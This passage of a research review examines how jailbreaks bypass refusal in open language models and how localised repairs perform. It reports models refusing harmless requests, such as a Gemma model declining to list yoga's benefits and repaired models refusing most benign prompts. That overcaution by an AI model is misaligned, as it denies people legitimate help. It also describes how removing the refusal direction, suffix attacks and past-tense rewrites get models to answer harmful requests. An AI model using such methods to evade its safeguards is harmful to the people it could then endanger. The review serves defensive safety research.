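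The rankings fell into about five families when a family required a rank correlation of at least 0.6. One family covered problems with equally long numbers, for example, and another covered problems with a longer first number. At a threshold of 0.4 the rankings formed a single family, and as the threshold approached 1, each group of problems became its own family. The model seems to use a shared set of components for addition but rely on them differently across problem types. Its accuracy also varied, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points depending on whether the longer number came first.

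A study limited to three-digit sums might therefore describe a mechanism that doesn't fully carry over to sums with one longer number. Part of the variation could be sampling error, and ranking the connections again on new problems with the same digit counts would show how much. A comparable test for jailbreaks would repeat the search with new requests, then with another chat template, and report how many of the top components stayed the same.

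Results can even depend on the hardware. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration with the same code on a different graphics card, several AUROC scores changed by up to 0.21. They attribute this to numerical differences in how the programs find directions.

More data will not help if several explanations fit equally well. Circuit searches usually select the smallest set of components that preserves the behaviour. If either head A or head B is enough for refusal, a search can return A in one run and B in the next, and both meet the criterion. Neither result shows that an attack has to disable both heads to prevent refusal.

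Gong and colleagues found a milder version of this in GPT-2 Small. A circuit without the backup heads can explain the intact model well but fail when researchers remove the main heads. Adding the components their method ranked highest reduced their measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Testing circuits with heads removed can therefore distinguish between explanations that look equally good in ordinary runs.

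### The checks in studies of attacks

Among the studies of adversarial failures, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif's work on suffixes covers these problems best. They tested both necessity and sufficiency, and they patched whole attention outputs, which avoids the subspace illusion and makes a single redundant head much less of a problem. However, this located a route through the model rather than particular heads. The study of safety classifiers also has good evidence that its findings are stable, since suffixes from independent searches relied on the same neurons.

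Studies that name individual heads include fewer of these checks. Deng and colleagues compared their heads with random groups, but ranked heads by patching one at a time in one direction, which can miss heads that share a function. Their largest effects came from multiplying outputs by five, which may well produce states outside the normal range. Qian and Li tested their audio head on held-out recordings, but only in one direction, without copying its activation from a panicked recording into a neutral one. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo have not patched the failing acronyms.

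*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), a study of reasoning models, shows two of the checks conflicting. It switches off heads that suppress refusal one at a time to test them, and lists self-repair as a limitation. Switching off large groups would deal with some of the redundancy, but when generating replies the study switches off only the top 1% or 3% of heads, because removing more can make the output collapse. Garg and Beck accept more disruption in their study of damaged inputs. In a model with eight heads per layer, they replace the attention of four, six or all eight heads in a layer with equal attention to every available token. They try only three random groups of each size, although there are 70 possible groups of four.

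LOCA is more exposed to the subspace illusion than these studies because it patches single directions and chooses them separately for each jailbreak. Its directions come from an existing autoencoder, which makes the risk smaller than with DAS, but LOCA still picks the most effective from millions of feature-token combinations. A simple check is to patch the whole state at each token that LOCA selects. If this didn't restore the refusal but patching the selected features did, the features would probably be working through a route that neither the plain request nor the jailbreak had used.

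## Does a component found with one attack account for others?

In research on attacks, "attribution" can mean tracing the failure caused by a known attack to a component, as in all the patching experiments so far. It can also mean inferring the kind of attack from a component's activity. A component can be useful for one purpose and not the other. If every jailbreak worked by weakening the same head, that head would help explain all of them, but an analyst could not tell from its weakness which one an attacker had used.

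### One direction for refusal

The case for a shared mechanism begins with the refusal direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues looked for it in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's residual stream over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then took the difference:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

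Repeating this for every layer and every template token after the request gave them a set of candidates, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate prompts. To remove it, they subtracted the part of each state $x$ that lies along the direction, at every layer and token:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. The models then answered harmful requests that they normally refused. Adding $r$ at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

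Removing the direction can stop a model from refusing, but this doesn't show that jailbreaks work the same way. After the direction was removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 test requests without the developer's standard instructions, but only 22.6% with them. Something other than this direction must have kept most of the replies safe when the instructions were included.

Later work has found more than one refusal direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering with any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026)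 compares refused prompts with answered ones, whereas Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, so its "refusal direction" may differ from the one they would have found in the same model.

### Shifts that jailbreaks have in common

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared 25 types of jailbreak, applied to 352 harmful requests, in four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each type that worked well, they computed a "jailbreak vector" by averaging the difference between the model's states with and without the jailbreak over many contrastive pairs. They took these states from a middle layer at the end of the instruction.

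They then took 20 successful examples of each type and subtracted one type's vector at every token. The table gives the percentage of attacks of all types that still succeeded:

| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |
| Request hidden among writing tasks | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| Request as a titled Wikipedia article | 13.1 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
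| Random vector of the same length | 66.2 | 56.5 | 61.3 | 71.4 |

Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests made the models more likely to give harmful answers. Depending on the vector and model, 27% to 93% of these requests got harmful answers, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

These are large effects, and a vector from unreadable suffixes stopped roleplay attacks as well. But all the vectors share a starting point, the plain requests. If $a$ is the average state for one jailbreak type and $b$ the average for plain harmful requests, subtracting the vector from a state $h$ gives

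$$h - (a - b) = h - a + b$$

Every such subtraction therefore adds the average state of requests that the model usually refuses. This addition could restore refusals regardless of what the jailbreak contributed, and the random vector doesn't control for it. Repeating the experiment with the average state of plain harmless requests in place of $b$ would show how much of the effect comes from this addition.

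The vectors' shared starting point could also explain their similarity to one another, which Ball and colleagues treat as a sign of a common mechanism. The cosine similarities were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. If the average states for plain requests and for two unrelated jailbreaks were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two vectors from the plain requests to the jailbreaks would have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5.

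The steering experiment shows that none of these jailbreaks had disabled the later layers, since those layers produced refusals again once the states reaching them changed. However, the 2026 conference version concludes only that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common mechanism.

Ball and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks work by making a request look less harmful to the model. They built a harmfulness direction from harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them. Most of the effective jailbreaks weakened it, but those that weakened it more didn't always succeed more often. Hiding the request among writing tasks weakened it more than most other jailbreaks did, but succeeded on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B. In Qwen, a roleplay as an "evil confidant" weakened it less but succeeded 97% of the time.

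### The same few attention heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, looked for shared components instead of shared directions. They scored each head by how much its output at the last token lies along the refusal direction:

$$s_h = \frac{|O_h \cdot r|}{\|r\|}$$

In Llama-2 7B, which has 1,024 heads, a few heads such as 12.0 and 16.30 ranked near the top for all 50 harmful requests. Huang and colleagues then added up the scores of the top eight heads and found that four automated attacks each lowered the total compared with plain requests. One attack searched for suffixes, two used genetic algorithms to evolve readable prompts, and the last used random search guided by the model's output probabilities.

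The effects on individual heads varied more. The random-search attack almost completely bypassed head 12.1 but raised the score of head 16.15. Huang and colleagues conclude that different attacks weaken or bypass different heads, so their study is stronger evidence that attacks have a common outcome than that they target the same heads.

The score also ignores sign. A head that contributes +3 to refusal on the plain request and −3 under attack scores 3 both times, although its effect has reversed. The higher score of head 16.15 could therefore mean a stronger effect either towards refusal or against it.

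The choice of heads may exaggerate the drop. If Huang and colleagues chose the eight heads for their high scores on the plain request, almost any rewording would probably lower the total. Arditi and colleagues controlled for this in their suffix experiment. They also picked the eight heads that contributed most to refusal, and these contributions fell much further with the working suffix than with random ones. Neither study patched its eight heads to test whether restoring them would bring back the refusal. The harmful answers that Huang and colleagues published as examples came from switching off between 20 and 50 heads.

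### Predictors of success that do not transfer

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, present the main evidence against a shared mechanism. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests in five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes on the model's state at the last prompt token, averaged over layers, to predict whether an attack would succeed. On new prompts from the same attack methods, accuracy was over 80% in three models and at least 70% in the other two.

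Kirch and colleagues tested transfer by taking the ten most successful jailbreak methods and leaving one out of the training data each time. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically under 70% and often worse than random guessing. Transfer was better in the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety training. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

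The probes may have learned to recognise the attack method rather than what makes an attack work. Some methods succeed far more often than others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median success rate was 4% and the highest was 40%. A probe can therefore predict success fairly well just by recognising the method, but this doesn't work for a method it has never seen. Balancing successes and failures within each method would keep a probe from predicting success this way.

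A fixed threshold can also hide a signal that does transfer. Suppose a probe predicts success whenever its score is above 0, and a new method's wording raises every score by 3. Failed attacks now score between 1 and 2 and successful ones between 4 and 5. The probe still ranks them perfectly, but it predicts success every time, so its accuracy on a balanced test set is 50%. Reporting AUROC would reveal that the ranking is intact. Such a shift can't explain accuracy below 50% on balanced data, so the results below 50% suggest that some of what the probes learned was misleading for other attacks.

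Another result from Kirch and colleagues suggests that different attacks have something in common. They used the probes to alter the model's activations on 100 plain harmful requests, and the most effective version nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers. The probes were trained on attacks, but the features they found also influenced requests that contained no attack. Kirch and colleagues also say that universal features may exist that their probes can't detect.

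### Recognising harm and refusing it

An attack can stop a model from refusing a request without hiding from the model that the request is harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated refusal from the recognition of harm by reading the model's state at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the template. They used three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

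The informative cases were the model's mistakes, which included harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused, such as a question about how to "strangle" options (a trading strategy). The states of answered harmful requests were closer to those of other harmful requests at the end of the request, but closer to those of other answered requests at the end of the template. Similarly, the states of refused harmless requests were closer to those of other harmless requests at the first position and to those of other refused requests at the second. The first position therefore mainly reflects harm, and the second mainly reflects refusal.

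Steering supported the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. The evidence came from the yes-or-no test of harm that Deng and colleagues later adapted. On harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the models' answers from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left them as "No". In Llama-2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

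They then compared three kinds of attack. The table gives the percentage of successful jailbreaks whose state at the end of the request was still closer to harmful requests than to harmless ones:

| Model | GCG suffixes | Persuasive rewriting | Jailbreak templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

Persuasive rewriting often made harmful requests look harmless, while suffixes rarely did. Templates, which surround the request with other text, never did this in the Llama models but did almost half the time in Qwen2. The same type of attack may therefore work differently in different models.

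The suffix figures depend on the token at which Zhao and colleagues measured the signal. A suffix cannot change the states at earlier tokens, so the signal would survive any suffix if it was measured at the last token of the original request. Its survival at the last token of the suffix would be much more informative.

This distinction also affects how to interpret Ball and colleagues' harmfulness results, because they took their main measurements at the end-of-instruction marker. If that position mainly reflects refusal, the jailbreaks may have weakened refusal and left the recognition of harm intact. When they rebuilt their harmfulness direction by averaging over all tokens, the drop was smaller in three of the four models, which is consistent with this explanation.

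How a model represents harm also varies with the subject of the request. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. A component that detects harm in requests about violence may therefore contribute little when the request is about fraud, even under the same attack.

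### Whether the two sides measure the same thing

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they compare different prompts and test different outcomes:

| Study | Prompts compared | Outcome tested |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | harmful and harmless requests | whether one direction controls refusal |
| Ball and colleagues | requests with and without a jailbreak | whether one jailbreak's vector stops others |
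| Huang and colleagues | plain requests and four attacks | how strongly eight heads act along the refusal direction |
| Kirch and colleagues | successful and failed jailbreaks | whether a probe predicts success for a new method |
| Zhao and colleagues | requests grouped by harm and by refusal | which signal remains in a successful jailbreak |

All five sets of results are compatible if attacks differ early in processing and converge later. A persuasive rewrite might hide the harm, while a suffix draws attention away from the request, and both would leave the refusal direction weak just before the reply. A late component found with one attack would then matter for many others, but an early one might not.

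Even for suffixes alone, the refusal direction doesn't seem to fully explain why attacks succeed. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) linked a suffix's success on new targets to how strongly it pushes the model's state away from the refusal direction, and also to the size of its shifts in unrelated directions. Such differences are one reason LOCA explains each jailbreak separately.

Patching across attacks would test the idea. A researcher could take a request that the model refuses when asked plainly but answers under either of two attacks, find the heads that restore refusal under the first attack, and copy those heads' outputs from the plain request into the second. Suppose the heads restore 80% of the refusal score under a suffix attack. If they also restored 75% under a persuasive rewrite, the two attacks would probably depend on the same heads, whereas 10% would suggest that they depend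 on different components. Heads that write the refusal signal just before the reply would restore refusal under almost any attack, so results for earlier layers would be more informative.

### Inferring the attack from a component

Ball and colleagues found that activation differences cluster by type of jailbreak. For most types this is unsurprising, since all examples of a type share a template that anyone could recognise by reading the prompt. The GCG suffixes also formed a cluster, although each was different and unreadable. But computing these differences requires the activations for the plain request, which someone monitoring real conversations wouldn't have.

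A component that reacts to most attacks of one type can still be a poor guide to which attack someone used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head reacts to 90% of persuasion attacks and 20% of all others, and that persuasion makes up 5% of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks:

| | Head reacts | Head does not react | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other attacks | 190 | 760 | 950 |
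| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

The head reacts 235 times, but only 45 of these are persuasion attacks:

$$P(\text{persuasion} \mid \text{reaction}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.95} \approx 0.19$$

A reaction raises the probability that the attack is persuasion from 5% to about 19%, so another kind of attack is still much more likely. The absence of a reaction is more useful, because it lowers the probability to about 0.7%.

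Reducing the head's reactions to other attacks would help most. If it reacted to only 1% of them, about 83% of its reactions would be to persuasion. Adding a second head with the original rates would raise that share from 19% to about 52% when both react, but only if their errors were independent. Two heads that respond to the same weak refusal signal would tend to err on the same prompts.

The calculation also assumes that every prompt is an attack. Suppose only 1,000 prompts in a million are attacks and the head reacts to 1% of the ordinary ones. It would react to 9,990 ordinary prompts as well as the 235 attacks, and the chance that a reaction indicates persuasion would fall to about 0.4%. Attackers may also adapt their prompts to avoid triggering internal signals they know about.

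Both kinds of attribution require access to a model's activations. Developers have this access to their own models, but outside researchers usually need models with published weights. The published tests of whether mechanisms carry over between attacks therefore mostly use open models with up to tens of billions of parameters. Arditi and colleagues, who tested the largest of these, caution that their findings may not hold for larger models or the leading proprietary ones.

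## Does finding the component help to repair the failure?

A successful repair does not prove that the repaired component caused the failure, because changing a component that had nothing to do with the failure can also stop it. Repair is still a practical way to check a localisation, since anyone who can read a model's activations can usually change them too. If a few heads cause a jailbreak, changing those heads should stop it and leave everything else alone. The mitigation for suffix attacks follows this reasoning by weakening unusually dominant attention contributions.

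### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found this mismatch in work on facts. Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to decide where to apply ROME, their method for replacing a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. Hase and colleagues asked whether ROME works best at the layers where tracing locates the fact. They took 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew, replaced each with a false one at various layers, and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

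$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

The correlation between the tracing effect and this score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Tracing had little variation left to explain, because ROME nearly always worked, with an average score above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But this can't be the whole reason tracing explained so little. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

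They conclude that tracing shows where the model carries the information during a run, while editing shows where a change can alter the output. An edit at one layer may override what several others contribute, so a successful edit neither confirms nor refutes the tracing result, whether it is made at the traced layer or elsewhere.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) reached a similar conclusion about attention heads. They began with an existing method that uses probes to select 16 of a model's 1,024 heads, then adds a vector to each selected head's output to make the model more truthful. With the method's standard vectors, the selected heads worked far better than 16 random groups of the same size ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), a comparison most researchers would accept as a good control.

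Wang and Veitch then replaced the standard vectors with edits trained to produce truthful answers. Editing the selected heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning across the whole model, but so did editing many of the random groups. When they edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five of the edits matched the fine-tuned model, and none of those five heads had a high probe accuracy.

A likely reason is that every head writes to the residual stream, so a well-trained edit at many different heads can push the later layers towards the same answers. Wang and Veitch's result shows that the success of a trained repair is very weak evidence that the selection was right. It doesn't show that patching selects badly, because they selected their heads with probes.

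### Rescaling heads linked to a change of tense

Some chat models refuse a harmful request in the present tense but answer it in the past tense. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) used this weakness to find and repair attention heads in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They rewrote 100 harmful requests in the past tense, 20 times each, and separated the pairs where the model refused only the present-tense version from those where it refused both.

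They estimated how important each connection between components was, using a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over 100 steps between the two runs. They then kept the heads that appeared mainly or only in the circuits for successful attacks, which left 7 to 11 heads per model.

The groups also differed in the answers attached to the prompts. For the successful attacks, Park and colleagues attached the model's harmful answer to the past-tense prompt and a refusal to the present-tense one. For the failed attacks, they attached safe answers to both. A head that stands out only in the first group might therefore be responding to harmful text in the answer. Their probe results do not rule this out. The best head in Llama, 13.25, distinguished past from present with 77% accuracy, but some of the other heads did no better than chance.

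Setting the selected heads to zero lowered the attack success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with one or two points for random heads. ASGuard, their repair, is gentler. It multiplies each number in a head's output by its own learned factor:

$$H' = H \odot s$$

For example, scaling the output (2, −1, 4) by the factors (0.5, 1, 0) gives (1, −1, 0). Training adjusts only these factors, to make the model more likely to refuse the past-tense requests.

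The last stage fine-tunes the model on refusals while a stronger set of factors is in place, then removes the factors. This is meant to make the model learn a way of refusing that doesn't depend on the vulnerable heads. The table gives percentages for the original model, the model with rescaled heads, and the final model, in that order. "Harmless requests refused" is measured on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

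| Model | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 / 13 / 8 | 28.9 / 66.2 / 66.8 | 68.2 / 64.3 / 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 / 37 / 8 | 12.9 / 42.6 / 70.5 | 74.2 / 73.1 / 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 / 26 / 19 | 70.5 / 72.4 / 88.0 | 72.2 / 50.3 / 72.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28 / 17 / 9 | 43.5 / 48.8 / 69.2 | 60.5 / 59.5 / 60.6 |

The attack became much less effective on all four models, and general knowledge hardly changed in the final versions. However, the middle column shows that the repaired Qwen refused 70.5% of the harmless prompts, more than five times as many as before, although Park and colleagues describe ASGuard as minimising over-refusal.

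Ordinary fine-tuning can be worse. On OLMo, training data with 30% refusals reduced attack success to 8%, about the same as ASGuard, but the model then refused 91.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 69.2% under ASGuard. ASGuard seems to offer a better trade-off there, although it still makes the model refuse many harmless prompts.

The paper's summary score obscures much of this drawback. Half of the score is the fall in attack success, and the other half averages three measures, one of which rises when the model refuses more toxic prompts. On Qwen, fine-tuning with 30% refusals produced a model that refused 98.5% of the harmless prompts and still scored 58.7, compared with 58.8 for ASGuard.

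It is also hard to tell how specific the repair is to tense. The prompts for finding the heads, training the repair and testing it all came from the same 100 requests. Park and colleagues also tested the repaired Llama on two other attacks, and the success rate fell from 15% to 1% for GCG suffixes and from 30% to 15% for requests rewritten in formal logic. They take this as a sign that the repair generalises, but a model that refuses two-thirds of harmless prompts that look suspicious would probably resist many attacks anyway.

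When the researchers repeated the search on the repaired Llama, ten of the 11 heads no longer appeared. They also report that probe accuracy on head 10.19 rose from 71.88% to 73.44%, and suggest that fine-tuning sharpened the head's response to tense. These figures match 46/64 and 47/64 when rounded, so if the test set had 64 prompts, the rise comes from one prompt.

### Steering with safety heads and continuation heads

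Deng and colleagues turned their safety heads and continuation heads into a repair called Head Competition Steering. It runs the model three times for every token of the reply: once unmodified, once with the safety heads amplified, and once with the continuation heads amplified. It then combines the logits:

$$z_{\text{HCS}} = z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}} - z_{\text{cont}})$$

Both amplified runs multiply the chosen heads' outputs by three, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. In an invented example with $\alpha = 2$, the logits are:

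| Token | Unmodified | Safety heads × 3 | Continuation heads × 3 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 + 2(2 − 0.5) = 4 |
| "Sure" | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 + 2(2.5 − 3.5) = 1 |

The unmodified model would begin with "Sure", but the combined logits favour "Sorry". Subtracting one amplified run from the other also cancels any effect amplification has on both runs, including some of the damage.

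Three runs per token make this expensive, so Deng and colleagues trained a second version of each model to imitate the steered one. They collected steered replies to the harmful requests in AdvBench, then fine-tuned a small set of added weights to match the steered model's predictions at each token of those replies. The resulting distilled model needs only one run per token. The results are percentages, and IFEval is a test of following instructions:

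| | JailbreakBench attack success | MaliciousInstruct attack success | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA-2-7B** | 26 | 58 | 47.1 | 31.6 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 8 | 10 | 44.2 | 26.3 |
| Steering | 11 | 10 | 48.1 | 29.8 |
| Distilled | 9 | 12 | 47.7 | 31.4 |
| Steering, random heads | 24 | 53 | 47.1 | 28.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 36 | 68 | 74.1 | 72.5 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 18 | 11 | 70.6 | 59.2 |
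| Steering | 9 | 7 | 71.8 | 61.6 |
| Distilled | 8 | 5 | 74.1 | 71.9 |
| Steering, random heads | 30 | 67 | 74.0 | 65.1 |

The distilled models are the most impressive result because they resist the attack about as well as the steered ones and keep nearly all of the original models' abilities. On LLaMA-2, ordinary safety fine-tuning stopped the attack equally well, so the distilled model's only advantage there is that it keeps more of the original model's abilities.

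The exact success rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because the comparisons of different values of $\alpha$ use JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct, which are also the test sets. The choice of $\alpha$ matters a lot, since on LLaMA-2 with $\alpha = 1$ the attack still succeeded on 20% and 28% of requests.

Deng and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal. MMLU and IFEval contain few prompts that a model is likely to refuse, and the distilled models learned only from replies to harmful requests. ASGuard left Llama's MMLU score unchanged while more than doubling its refusals of harmless prompts, and the distilled models could have the same problem.

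### Damage close to the repaired prompt

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to detect this kind of damage. They ran 15,314 prompts from existing jailbreak collections on eight open models and used a classifier to find 6,380 harmful answers. A language model then ranked these answers by harmfulness in pairwise comparisons. The researchers reviewed the top 200 for each model by hand and kept 50 per model, so repairs are tested on 400 verified failures that the models actually produced.

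Each failure comes with 29 related prompts. Nineteen are harmful variants: ten paraphrases, two translations, three with changed punctuation, three with spelling or grammar mistakes, and one with upper and lower case swapped. The other ten are harmless. Five of these keep the structure of the original request, and five reuse its harmful words.

The correction score is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model refuses, counting the original and its variants. The preservation score is the percentage of harmless neighbours that it doesn't refuse. Canesse and colleagues tested four methods on four of the models. Each cell gives correction, then preservation:

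| Model | No steering | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer | AST | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 |
| Llama 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 |

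The paper calls these methods activation patching, but they all steer the model along directions in its activations rather than copying activations between paired runs. AST adds the same refusal direction on every prompt, and CAST adds it only when the model's state resembles those for harmful prompts. AdaSteer adjusts its strength along two directions, one for refusal and one for harmfulness. AlphaSteer computes its steering vector from the model's state on the prompt, and is designed to keep that vector close to zero for harmless prompts. The methods choose their layers by general rules rather than by tracing the failure, so the results can't show whether localisation helps, but they do provide a baseline that a localised repair would have to beat.

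AST is the clearest example of a repair that causes over-refusal. On Gemma, it raised correction from 18% to 87%, but the model then refused more than 70% of the harmless neighbours. Measuring attack success alone would have missed this. The kind of harmless prompt affected also varied. With AlphaSteer, Llama mostly refused harmless prompts that had the same structure as the original, while with CAST, Gemma did worse on those that shared the original's harmful words.

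MMLU and the preservation score can't replace each other. Some of the worst damage barely changed MMLU scores. CAST lowered Llama's MMLU score by only 0.07 points and Gemma's by 0.52, but it lowered their preservation scores by 26.3 and 22.0 points. AlphaSteer lowered Mistral's MMLU score by 10.3 points but its preservation score by only 3.4. The preservation score counts any reply that isn't a refusal, so a confused answer to a harmless question passes.

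The ranking of methods may not carry over to larger models. On Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, AST preserved 94.5% of the harmless neighbours and AlphaSteer only 74.8%, the opposite of their order on all four smaller models. AlphaSteer corrected more of the harmful prompts (79.7% against 62.5%), so there was still a trade-off between correcting harmful prompts and preserving harmless ones.

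PatchBench could be useful for localisation too. Even without steering, the models refused 18% to 40% of the harmful prompts, although every original had produced a harmful answer. Where a change of punctuation was enough to restore the refusal, the original and the variant form a very close contrastive pair. A researcher could use that pair to trace the failure, repair the components this identifies, and test the repair on the other prompts.

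### Would other components have worked as well?

A study can show that localisation caused an improvement only if it also gives the same treatment to components chosen in some other way. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) does this for unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge. It compares components chosen by tracing with random ones that have the same number of parameters. It also tries training all the MLPs, and a random selection of them, because a simple rule such as "change only the MLPs" might give the same benefit without tracing.

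Park and colleagues ran such a comparison on Llama. They picked ten heads that had appeared in none of the circuits and put them through the full ASGuard procedure:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42 | 28.9 | 68.2 |
| Random heads rescaled | 25 | 43.3 | 67.4 |
| Selected heads rescaled | 13 | 66.2 | 64.3 |
| Random heads, then fine-tuning | 5 | 89.0 | 68.2 |
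| Selected heads, then fine-tuning | 8 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

Fine-tuning the random heads stopped slightly more attacks than fine-tuning the selected ones. The evidence for the selected heads is that fine-tuning them led to 22 points less over-refusal. That difference is sizeable, but it comes from one random group in one model. Only five of Wang and Veitch's 24 random heads worked as well as full fine-tuning, so the result could depend heavily on which heads were drawn.

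The results for rescaling alone support localisation less than Park and colleagues suggest. Rescaling the selected heads lowered attack success by 29 points and added 37 points of over-refusal, while rescaling random heads lowered attack success by 17 points and added 14 points of over-refusal. Rescaling random heads therefore added less over-refusal for each point of attack success it removed. A weaker rescaling of the selected heads might have done better than the random one, which could be tested by varying the strength of both repairs and comparing over-refusal at equal attack success.

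Deng and colleagues' comparison has a clearer result and covers both of their models. Steering with random heads barely reduced attack success, so the choice of heads matters for stopping the attack. But much of the loss in instruction following seems to come from the steering procedure itself, since Qwen's IFEval score fell by 7.4 points with random heads and 10.9 with the selected ones.

Even this doesn't show that patching was needed to find the heads. After patching, Deng and colleagues also sorted their heads by switching each one off, and the random heads went through neither step. A closer control would sort ten random heads with the same switching-off test and steer with the best of them. If that worked nearly as well, most of the benefit would be due to the sorting.

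Even accurate localisation might not give a clean repair if the model also uses the component for other tasks. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithm fixed and varied only the model. Under all three algorithms tested, models that kept different kinds of knowledge more separate lost the target knowledge with less damage to the rest. If a head that carries a jailbreak also helps with ordinary questions about the past, changing it will affect the answers to those questions. Changing random components could then give better results in the comparison even though the localisation was correct.

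Separating these explanations requires knowing the true location in advance. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning, fixes which parameters will store certain knowledge before the model sees the data. Without a known location, the paper points out, scoring one localisation method against another only measures whether they agree. Researchers could build a version for jailbreaks by training a weakness into chosen heads, then checking whether patching finds them and whether a repair there causes less over-refusal than the same repair elsewhere.
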